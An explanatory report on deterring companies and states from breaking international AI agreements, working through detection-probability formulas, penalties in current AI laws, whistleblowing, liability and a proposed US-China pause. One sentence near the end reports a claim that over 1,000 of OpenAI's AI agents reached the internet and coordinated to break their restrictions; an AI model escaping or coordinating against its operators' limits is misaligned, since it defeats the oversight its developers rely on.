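# Deterring companies and deterring states from breaking AI agreements

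## Who could break an AI agreement, and how deterrence is calculated

An AI agreement is an international agreement that limits the development or deployment of advanced AI. Either a company or a government could break one. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, might secretly train a larger model than the agreement allows. A government might run a forbidden project in a military laboratory, or have a company run it. If a company cheats, a government can fine it, shut it down, cut off its chip supply and jail its managers, and the company's own staff can report it. If a government cheats, only other governments can punish it, and they decide whether and how to do so.

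Deterrence means discouraging a violation by making the violator expect to lose more than it gains. How likely detection must be depends on what the violator stands to gain, what it would lose if caught, and whether anyone would act on the discovery. Monitoring that would deter a company may therefore do little to deter a state.

No binding international limit on AI development exists as of December 2026, though the United States and China have held talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. They held a dialogue in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Later that month both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits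 of AI, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, neither of which contains a limit that anyone could violate.

### Promises between states, laws for companies

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows what a real limit might look like, in fifteen draft articles with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit which holds that superintelligent AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will to adopt the articles does not yet exist.

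Under the draft, each state promises the others not to develop superintelligence, and to prohibit and prevent its development by anyone within its jurisdiction. The central limit is on training, the computation that produces a model. Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, a computer's individual arithmetic steps), which is slightly less than developers were using for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval from inspectors.

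Companies do not sign the agreement, so it binds them through domestic law. Every state must create or empower an agency that penalises forbidden research heavily enough to deter it, and must change its statutes where the agency lacks the power. The United States has changed its laws to implement treaties before. After ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, it passed an implementing act in 1998 that bound American firms, and after ratifying the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, it amended its Clean Air Act.

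Monitoring also covers both companies and states. Within 120 days, states must move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities, where inspectors and instruments monitor how the chips run. Staff who report violations are protected from retaliation and have a right to asylum, and contracts that would silence them are void. States also use their own satellites and intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and one with 10,000 can probably be found. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that one with fewer than 100 would be hard to find.

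A state suspected of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. An Executive Council can then order an inspection, demand that the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party may take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from sabotage by cyberattack to military strikes on data centres.

A major weakness of this procedure is that it does not bind the two strongest parties, the United States and China, in the way it binds a company or a small state. They are the council's only initial members, and its decisions to act require consensus, so each could block a surprise inspection on its own territory. Read literally, the rule would also let each block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each of the two run its own verification effort, and by letting a party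 take Protective Actions first and face the council's review afterwards. But enforcement against either country still depends on the other's willingness to act.

### The deterrence threshold

The standard way of calculating deterrence goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*, later reprinted as Becker (1974). Becker explained offending by people's costs and benefits rather than by a special psychology. In his account, a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere.

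The same comparison gives a threshold for an AI agreement. Let G be what a successful violation would bring, over and above what compliance would bring. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers the violation in time to act on it. Let L be the loss that a caught violator suffers, again compared with having complied. Suppose first that detection cancels the gain: the authorities stop the training run and destroy the model. The violator then ends up with G if nobody notices, which has probability 1 − p, and with −L if somebody does. The expected value of violating is

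(1 − p)G − pL.

Compliance is worth zero by definition, so violating stops paying when this expression falls to zero. Multiplying out gives G − pG − pL = 0, or G = p(G + L), and so

p* = G / (G + L).

The deterrence threshold, p*, is the lowest detection probability at which a violation has no expected profit. With a gain of $100 million and a loss of $300 million, it is 100/400, or 25 percent. At a detection probability of 20 percent, the expected profit is 80 − 60 = $20 million. At 30 percent, it is 70 − 90, an expected loss of $20 million.

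If the authorities only take away the violator's gain and add no penalty, L in the formula is zero and the threshold is 100 percent. Under a regime that halts illegal training runs without punishing anyone, a violator who is caught loses only what it had already spent on the run.

Now suppose the violator keeps the gain. The model has already earned its money, or copies of it are out of reach. The violator gets G whether or not anyone notices and pays L only if caught, so the expected value is G − pL and the threshold becomes

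p* = G / L.

This is the case in Becker's original formula, where the offender keeps the income from the offence and pays the penalty out of it. The same $100 million and $300 million now give 33 percent, which is not much worse. The formulas differ more when the gain is larger than the loss. With a gain of $400 million and a loss of $300 million, the first formula gives 57 percent and the second gives 133 percent. No probability exceeds 100 percent, so no amount of monitoring deters this violator, which would break the agreement and pay the penalty even if it were certain to be caught.

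Most AI violations would probably fall somewhere between the two cases. Regulators can confiscate chips, but engineers remember what they learned. If the violator keeps a share k of the gain after detection, the probability of detection needed to deter is G / ((1 − k)G + L). For a gain of 100 and a loss of 60, this threshold rises from 63 percent when the violator keeps none of the gain to 91 percent when it keeps half. It reaches 100 percent when the violator keeps 60 percent, and above that share even certain detection would not deter.

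Deterrence also requires a response to detected violations. If a response follows detection with probability r, the violator suffers with probability p × r, so the detection probability p must be at least the old threshold divided by r.

| Gain | Loss | Chance of a response | Threshold if detection cancels the gain | Threshold if the violator keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 100% | 25% | 33% |
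| 100 | 300 | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 100 | 300 | 20% | none (125%) | none (167%) |
| 100 | 900 | 20% | 50% | 56% |
| 400 | 300 | 100% | 57% | none (133%) |

In the third row, even perfect monitoring would not deter the violator, who expects to go unpunished four times in five even when caught. Whenever r is below the original threshold, spending on detection is wasted until the response becomes more credible or more severe.

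All these quantities are the violator's own estimates, which matters especially for superintelligence. A developer that shares MIRI's view of the danger sees no gain in building it and doesn't need to be deterred. The penalties are for those who disagree, so Scher and colleagues want deterrence to hold even for actors who wrongly expect the technology to benefit them. Such actors may estimate G to be very high.

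### Certainty, speed and the ability to pay

In the second formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty. In the first, doubling the chance of detection deters more, because detection also removes the gain. For example, if a violator gains 100 when undetected and loses 300 when detected, the chance of detection must exceed 25 percent to deter the violation. If the chance is 14 percent, doubling it to 28 percent is enough. Doubling the loss to 600 instead lowers the threshold only to 14.3 percent, so the violator still expects a small net gain.

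Becker showed that a violator who dislikes risk reacts more strongly to an increase in the penalty than to the same percentage increase in the chance of conviction, and that the reverse is true of one who likes risk. Judges had long said that certainty deterred more than severity, which on Becker's account implies that offenders, on balance, like risk. We don't know whether the same is true of the boards of AI companies or of military general staffs.

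The evidence on ordinary crime favours certainty of punishment over severity. Nagin's *Deterrence* reviews five studies of imprisonment that he considered convincing. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia had no apparent effect. Young people in Florida did not measurably change their behaviour when they turned 18 and became subject to adult penalties, and a national survey of young men gave similar results. Under California's "three strikes" law, offenders who faced 25 years or more for their next serious offence had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than a comparison group, a modest effect for so severe a threat. The strongest result came from a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, in which people paid when threatened with a short jail stay that was imminent and nearly certain.

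Nagin concluded from this that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. He also pointed out that punishment depends on a chain of probabilities: arrest, conviction given arrest, and prison given conviction. The r in the formula above is the later part of that chain. However, the evidence concerns individuals and mostly street crime, so it is a weak guide to how a corporation would act and a weaker one for a government.

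The theory is less settled on how the speed of punishment affects deterrence. Nagin notes that anyone would rather pay a fine later, but that a person facing prison may reasonably want to get it over with. For a company, the first point matters more. If it discounts future money at 10 percent a year, a $300 million penalty that arrives after five years of litigation is equivalent to about $186 million today, and the threshold in the first example rises from 25 to 35 percent.

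With AI, there is a stronger reason to detect violations quickly. A secret project has a response window, the time between its start and the point at which no response can undo its advantage. The window might close when the project gains a decisive advantage, a lead in AI large enough to let its holder override rivals or escape punishment. If the violation is discovered after that point, the violator keeps its gain and others can no longer impose the penalty. The deterrence formula should therefore use the probability of detection within the window, which is 30 percent if a monitoring system would eventually uncover 90 percent of violations but only a third of those while the window was open.

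The severity of punishment is also limited. Becker found that if offenders are neutral about risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those extremely hard, since policing costs money and fines do not, but this works only if offenders can pay. Lawyers call a violator judgment-proof when it cannot pay a penalty as large as the harm it has done, so the threat of that penalty fails to deter it. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets could gain $100 million by cheating. Even if the statute allows a fine of $1 billion, the company can lose only its assets and the gain. Its threshold is therefore 100/150, or 67 percent, rather than the 9 percent it would be if the company could pay the full fine. If it can put the gain beyond the reach of creditors, even certain detection would not deter it.

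A large developer could pay a very big fine, but it could not pay compensation for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. It may still be possible to deter, because the penalty only has to exceed what the developer would gain from breaking the agreement, not the harm to everyone else. If the developer can't pay a large enough fine, the law has to use penalties that don't depend on its ability to pay, such as prison for managers or the loss of chips.

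### Defiance, shielding and state direction

The formulas assume a single violator facing a single enforcer. An AI agreement involves at least three parties: the company, its own government and the other governments. The relationship between the company and its government changes nearly every number in the formulas.

A company may defy its government by secretly training a forbidden model. The government wants to stop it and can use ordinary law enforcement to do so. It can demand sales records from chip distributors, require owners to register their clusters, question the technicians who build data centres, and send in the police. The government is almost certain to respond once it detects the training, so r is near 1.

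Shielding occurs when a government fails or refuses to punish a violation by a company under its jurisdiction. The government may value the company's lead, fear job losses, or prefer not to investigate. If the company had a threshold of 25 percent and now expects its government to act in only one case out of five, no amount of domestic monitoring will deter it, as the third row of the table shows. Any remaining deterrence has to come from abroad, through pressure on the government or measures against the company itself, such as cutting it off from foreign suppliers.

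A violation is state-directed when the government orders, funds or controls it. The company may then face a penalty for obeying the agreement, and its government hides the project using secrecy laws and counter-intelligence that no private firm has. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that moving chips into declared facilities may give too little assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own search for them. An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), treated well-resourced states as the main threat for this reason. Many of its methods would also work for regulating companies at home, but it left the easier problem of less capable adversaries to future work. An estimate of p for a company hiding from its own police is therefore of little use for estimating p when the police are helping it hide.

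### When a company's act counts as the state's

International law has rules for deciding who is responsible for a violation. The usual reference is the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. A state is generally not responsible for what private persons do, with four main exceptions that matter for AI.

A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, so a training run at a defence ministry's laboratory is the state's act even if the laboratory exceeded its orders. A state is also responsible for what a company does when the company is exercising governmental authority given to it by the state's law, or is acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Finally, a state is responsible for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

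Most disputes would be over direction or control, and the test is strict. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for violations of the laws of war by the contras, the rebels it had financed, trained and equipped in Nicaragua. Responsibility would have required effective control over the particular operations in which the violations took place. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later proposed a looser test of overall control for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the court declined to use it for state responsibility. Under the court's test, a government could own shares in a frontier developer, sell it cheap electricity and buy most of its output without being responsible for its illegal training run. The government would be responsible if it had instructed the developer to carry out the run, but another government would need to obtain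 evidence of that instruction.

Shielding usually falls short of that test, but the state is still responsible for its own failure. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the same court held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy, though it did not treat the initial attack as Iran's act. Once Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and chose to prolong it, the occupation became an act of the state. Similarly, if a government discovered an illegal model at one of its companies and then took it over for national use, the violation would become the state's own act.

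Under the MIRI draft, each party promises not to conduct forbidden training runs and not to permit anyone in its jurisdiction to conduct them, so a complaining state need not prove that the government ordered a run. It may have to prove that the government did too little to prevent it. In its 2007 judgment on the genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice interpreted a duty to prevent as a duty to use all means reasonably available, not as a guarantee of success. A government shielding a violator would surely plead that it had tried. The draft narrows that defence by requiring a party that discovers a run above the limits to report and halt it, so the dispute becomes about what the government knew and when.

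None of this provides an enforcer. A state harmed by a breach may take proportionate countermeasures, such as suspending obligations it owes to the violator, but the general rules do not allow it to use force. The draft's Protective Actions go further and rely on a right of pre-emptive self-defence that many governments dispute. Doubt about attribution also helps the violator well before any court hears the case. Other governments will hesitate longer over sanctions, let alone air strikes, if the culprit might be a rogue company, and each month of delay leaves less time to respond.

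## Fines, prison and insider reports: what a frontier developer would face

No law yet punishes a frontier developer for a secret training run that an AI agreement forbids. If the developer's own government wanted to enforce the agreement, the closest guides to what the developer would face are the fines in existing AI laws and the much harsher penalties in a bill before the US Congress.

### Fines in existing AI laws

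The European Union and three American states have passed laws with penalties for frontier developers. The laws require developers to assess risks, publish safety information or report serious incidents, but none caps the size of a training run.

| Law | Maximum fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 (power to fine) |
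| California, Transparency in Frontier AI Act | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

Illinois copied its penalties from New York, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. In all three states, only the attorney general can seek these fines. The EU's maximum fine is much larger for a big company. A developer with $50 billion in turnover could owe $1.5 billion.

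California's law does not precisely define what counts as one violation, so its attorney general could count each missed duty or each model separately. Even if a court accepted a separate violation for every day, six months of cheating would cost about $180 million. An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would set a daily penalty by law. Legisletter's *S. 2938* puts the penalty for deploying an advanced system without complying at no less than $1 million a day. At that minimum rate, a fine would take almost three years to reach $1 billion.

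Neither the European Commission nor California's attorney general appears to have fined a frontier developer under these laws so far, and the other two states cannot start issuing fines until January. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Axios expected any scrutiny to come under existing consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws.

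### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, would go much further. It would permanently ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that this means systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That is ten times the limit in the MIRI draft. The pause would last until a new federal department had enough staff and clear rules, and developers would then need a charter from the department.

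*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explains the corporate death penalty as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The penalties also cover attempts, so prosecutors would not have to wait until a forbidden model existed.

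The bill has not passed, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) considered it unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress that sits until January. Casar has since said that the next Congress should prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would also outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors have said that current models can automate such research, so by their own description the bill would ban products already on sale. That would make deterrence harder, because a developer that had to withdraw its existing models would gain far more by cheating than it would under a limit on future models alone.

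Reason also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness is easier to prove than intent, so violations that are detected would be more likely to be punished. But a manager could also go to prison for a violation that nobody planned.

### The threshold for a $5 billion gain

Assume that the secret run would bring the developer $5 billion more than compliance would, and that the whole company is worth $500 billion. These are stipulated figures, not estimates of any real company. Assume too that punishment always follows detection. The formulas then give these deterrence thresholds:

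| Penalty | Loss | Threshold if the developer forfeits the gain | Threshold if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine at California's maximum | $1 million | 99.98% | none (500,000%) |
| A very large fine | $2 billion | 71% | none (250%) |
| Dissolution of the company | $500 billion | 1% | 1% |

A $1 million fine cannot deter the developer at any probability of detection, because the developer keeps its gain and pays only one five-thousandth of its profit. A $2 billion fine, roughly what the EU could impose on a company with a turnover of $67 billion, also fails unless the authorities take away the gain as well. Even then, they would have to catch the developer seven times in ten to deter it.

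The threat of losing the company would deter the developer from the run even if the probability of detection were only 1 percent, provided the developer believed that the government would carry out the threat. A government might hesitate to dissolve a company that employs thousands of people and supplies its own ministries. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the hope of a government bailout among the things that weaken a firm's incentive to take care, because a bailout limits the firm's losses. If the developer thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the government would dissolve it, the detection probability needed to deter it rises to about 10 percent. If the government were certain to collect a $50 billion fine and the gain from the run after detecting it, the threshold would be slightly lower, at 9 percent.

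Prison affects the people who make the decision. Suppose a chief executive would personally receive $50 million from the run and would give up $1 billion to avoid a long sentence. If detection also cost the executive the $50 million, a chance of detection above about 5 percent would be enough to deter them, however small the company's fine. That figure assumes that detection leads to conviction, which is far from certain for executives.

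The result changes most if the developer expects a decisive advantage. Suppose it thinks the run might produce a lead worth $5 trillion and would otherwise bring the usual $5 billion. If it puts the chance of that lead at 1 percent, its expected gain is about $55 billion, and the probability of detection needed for the threat of dissolution to deter it rises from 1 to 10 percent. If it puts the chance at 10 percent, the required probability is 50 percent. If it is sure of the lead, the required probability is 91 percent, and only detection before the lead becomes decisive counts.

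A developer worth only $5 billion has a threshold of 50 percent even if it faces dissolution, so the company most tempted to cheat may be one that is falling behind and will soon have little to lose.

### How often corporate crimes come to light

Nobody has measured how often developers get away with secret training runs, but research on other corporate crimes gives a rough idea of how much companies can hide.

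The best-known estimate of how much corporate fraud stays hidden comes from Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024). Counts of known frauds leave out the hidden ones, so they studied companies that had suddenly come under unusual scrutiny. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to expose old misconduct rather than share the blame for it. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that Andersen's clients had been more prone to fraud than other large American companies, so they used the extra fraud that surfaced among these clients to estimate how much remained hidden elsewhere.

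Only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, according to a study of Arthur Andersen's former clients, which also estimates that around 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in any given year. The true detection rate is probably lower, since the calculation assumes that the added scrutiny of those clients after Andersen's collapse exposed every fraud among them.

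Estimates for cartels are lower still. Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard, in *Price Fixing* (1991), studied American cases from 1961 to 1988 and put the chance of getting caught at 13 to 17 percent a year. They could only study cartels that the authorities had caught, so the rate for all cartels is probably lower. Peter Ormosi, in *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (2014), used a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations and found that the European authorities discover fewer than a fifth of the companies in cartels.

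At these detection rates, deterrence would require much larger penalties than current AI laws provide. If the developer had a one-in-three chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to be at least $10 billion on top of forfeiting the $5 billion gain, or $15 billion if it kept the gain. The yearly cartel rate calls for a still larger penalty, because a training run may be over in months. At 15 percent a year, the authorities would have only about an 8 percent chance of catching a six-month run, and the penalty on top of forfeiture would have to be about $59 billion. Dissolving the company would be enough in either case. But at either rate, even certain dissolution if caught would not deter a developer that saw a 10 percent chance of a decisive advantage.

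A secret training run may be easier to find than a fraud because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity, while a price-fixing agreement may need only a few conversations. However, a cartel's customers may notice that prices are too high, and an unreleased model has no customers who might notice something wrong.

Audits would help somewhat. From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety frameworks, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But the auditor might never see a cluster that the developer had left out of its records.

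### What employees can report

Employees know things that auditors do not. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), an earlier study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees exposed 17 percent, more than auditors (10 percent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator (7 percent).

A developer training a frontier model in secret would have to trust many people not to report it. Suppose 200 employees know about the run and each has a 0.2 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then 1 − 0.998^200, or 33 percent. If each employee has a 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 87 percent. Cutting the group to 50 people lowers these figures to 10 and 39 percent.

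Some AI company employees already publicly oppose their employers' plans. Fortune names a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. But a developer planning to cheat would keep such people off the project, and could tell the rest that the run was legal. Automation may also reduce the number of people who need to know. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was used in research and development.

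California has the most developed whistleblower protection for employees of AI companies. Its frontier AI law forbids developers from retaliating against staff who work on managing the risk of critical incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that these employees can sue over retaliation themselves, obtain court orders and recover their legal fees. Other staff have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal acts to the authorities.

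The Illinois law will also forbid retaliation and require anonymous reporting channels, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out. New York's act contains no such protection. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Congress has not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a 2025 bill that would protect AI employees nationwide.

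None of the three state laws pays people for reporting. Federal programmes do, but only for other offences. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, and in 2023 it paid one person almost $279 million. An employee of an AI developer could claim this reward only if keeping the run secret had also misled investors. The False Claims Act rewards people who expose fraud against the federal government, so it might apply if a developer had falsely certified its compliance to win a federal contract.

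Rewards appear to encourage employees to report fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees had exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where the government is a major customer and employees can often claim rewards under the False Claims Act, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Since a reward is a share of the penalty, small fines weaken detection as well as punishment. A 30 percent reward would be $600 million on a $2 billion fine but only $300,000 on a $1 million fine, which may be much less than an AI researcher would lose in unvested shares.

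Legal protection for whistleblowers often fails in practice. In 82 percent of cases with a named employee, the whistleblower reported being fired, quitting under duress or having their duties significantly changed. A lawsuit can bring compensation years later, but it may not repair a career in an industry with only a few leading employers. Foreign researchers who lose their jobs may also lose their right to stay in the country.

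An international agreement would face a further gap, because California's AI law protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and inside the company, but not to a foreign inspectorate. American trade-secret law likewise gives immunity only for confidential reports of suspected crimes to American officials or to a lawyer. An engineer who sent evidence to an international body might therefore be sued by their employer. This matters less when the government wants to stop the violation, as assumed here, but staff would be exposed if their government were shielding the company. The MIRI draft's asylum provision and ban on silencing contracts would partly fill this gap.

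### Lawsuits, bankruptcy and the incentive not to look

People harmed by AI systems can also sue for damages. OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits over deaths, mental distress and other alleged harms, according to Axios. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability, which would make developers pay even if they had been careful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Lawsuits would deter a secret training run only through the harm it might cause later, because no one can claim damages for a run that has harmed no one.

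That harm could exceed what any company can pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, compares a possible AI catastrophe with the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. Suppose the $500 billion developer's run has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected liability is only $5 billion. That is no more than the company expects to gain, so liability alone would barely discourage the run, even though the expected harm is ten times the expected profit.

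Friedman proposes making the other frontier developers pay what the culprit cannot, in proportion to how risky each of them is. Rivals would then have a financial reason to watch one another, which could raise the probability of detection. They often hire from the same pool of researchers and might hear of a secret project before a regulator did. A developer might take more risks if others share the bill, and Friedman would limit this by making the culprit pay until its own money runs out. Even with shared liability, the culprit and four rivals of the same size would together be worth $2.5 trillion, enough to cover only half of the damage in the example.

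Another proposal is to require developers to buy insurance. Insurers can inspect a developer, charge more for risky behaviour or refuse cover. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that this would need a carefully designed mandate that focuses on catastrophic risks and encourages a specialised insurer, ideally one owned by its policyholders. But insurers generally refuse to pay for deliberate illegal acts, so insurance would help mainly by adding another inspector.

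Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negligence law deters developers better than strict liability does when damages could bankrupt them. He imagines a developer with assets below $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1 percent risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company had taken reasonable care, and so spare it from liability. This is a good argument about careless developers, but it offers little here because a company that had knowingly broken the agreement could hardly claim to have taken reasonable care.

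Penalising the run itself, before it harms anyone, is more direct. The $500 billion developer could pay a $60 billion fine, which would be enough to deter it if violations were detected as often as cartels are. Deterring small developers would still require penalties other than fines.

Liability may also discourage developers from investigating risks. Ramakrishnan explains that a company that tests its product creates evidence for future plaintiffs. The results may help prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. Regulators push makers of other dangerous products to test anyway, but he sees no comparable regime for AI, so a self-interested developer has more reason not to test. Strict liability would only partly solve this, because juries could still award more against a company that knew of the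 risk.

A ban based on what models can do has a problem, because a developer may not know that its model has a forbidden trait until someone tests for it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its AI agents had got onto the internet and coordinated to break its restrictions. If discovering such behaviour exposes managers to 20 years in prison, some may prefer to run fewer tests. Punishing recklessness helps only if prosecutors can show that the managers knew of the risk they ignored.

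Ramakrishnan concludes that liability must be combined with advance regulation, in which the government or neutral experts ensure that developers investigate risks properly. The law could make failure to test an offence in itself and reduce penalties for developers that promptly report what they find. A limit on computing power avoids much of the difficulty, because inspectors can work out how much computation a run used without proving what the developer knew about the model's dangers.

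## How likely detection must be to deter a state: a proposed US-China pause

Only other states can punish a state, so the simplest penalty for breaking a US-China pause on AI development would be the end of the pause. If one country found out that the other had secretly resumed development, it would resume too.

### The pause in Plan A

Plan A is a proposal for such a pause from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects an unrestrained race to superintelligence to end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a story, which it offers as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. They make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than in 2030, when it would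 have arrived without the two governments' intervention, according to Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues' announcement of *AI 2040* (2026).

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the two countries would check on each other. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so auditors could follow every new chip from the factory. Sales records and the size of large data centres would reveal most existing chips. Each country would then move its chips into licensed data centres that the other audits. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. It calculates that a government that hid the remaining 1.5 percent and used them to train a military AI would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

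Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is less confident about how much time there would be. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause like the one in Plan A, which halts development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restarts it in 2040. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind each decide whether to honour the pause or secretly advance.

### Four payoffs and a threshold

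In Gan's main example, survival is worth 1 to each country and complete control over the strategic outcome is worth another 4. To calculate each country's payoff, Gan multiplies the value it can expect if no catastrophe occurs by the chance of avoiding one, then subtracts its costs.

| Outcome for a country | Share of control | Chance of catastrophe | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both pause | half | 10% | 0.2 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
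| Breakout: it advances and the rival does not respond | all | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Contested race: both advance | half | 40% | 0.8 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| Waiting while the rival advances | none | 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and did not measure them. No evidence shows how much either government would give up for control over the future, so the threshold below is a worked example and not an estimate of what would deter Washington or Beijing.

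Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Advancing gives it a payoff of 3.2 rather than 2.5 if its rival pauses, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if its rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, though each would get 2.5 if both paused.

Now suppose that monitoring has a probability p of revealing a secret advance in time. If nobody notices, the violator gets 3.2. If the rival notices, it restarts its own program and the violator gets only the 1.0 from a contested race. Cheating stops paying when

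3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p = 2.5,

and solving for p gives

p* = (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent.

The minimum detection probability is again G / (G + L). The gain G is 0.7, the value a breakout adds to that of cooperation. The loss L is 1.5, the value the violator loses when cooperation turns into a race. If the violation is detected, the rival restarts the race while it can still hold its position, which both penalizes the violator and cancels its gain.

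The threat to restart is credible in this example because carrying it out serves the rival's interest. Once the rival has discovered the violation, racing is worth 1.0 to it and continuing to wait is worth only 0.6, so no court or council needs to order it to respond.

### Why 32 percent deters but does not protect

At a detection probability of 32 percent, a country that tried to break out would still have a 68 percent chance of success. It is deterred because it would lose about twice as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding. Its average payoff from cheating would be 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as its payoff from complying.

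The other country may not find this reassuring, since its safety depends on its rival making the same calculation with the same estimates. A rival that valued control slightly more, or thought inspectors slightly less likely to catch it, would cheat and would probably not be caught.

Gan treats discoveries as random events that occur at an average rate of m per month, so the chance of at least one discovery within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With a 12-month window, a 32 percent chance of discovery requires about 0.032 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months on average, and leaves a 68 percent chance of a successful breakout. Reducing that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring.

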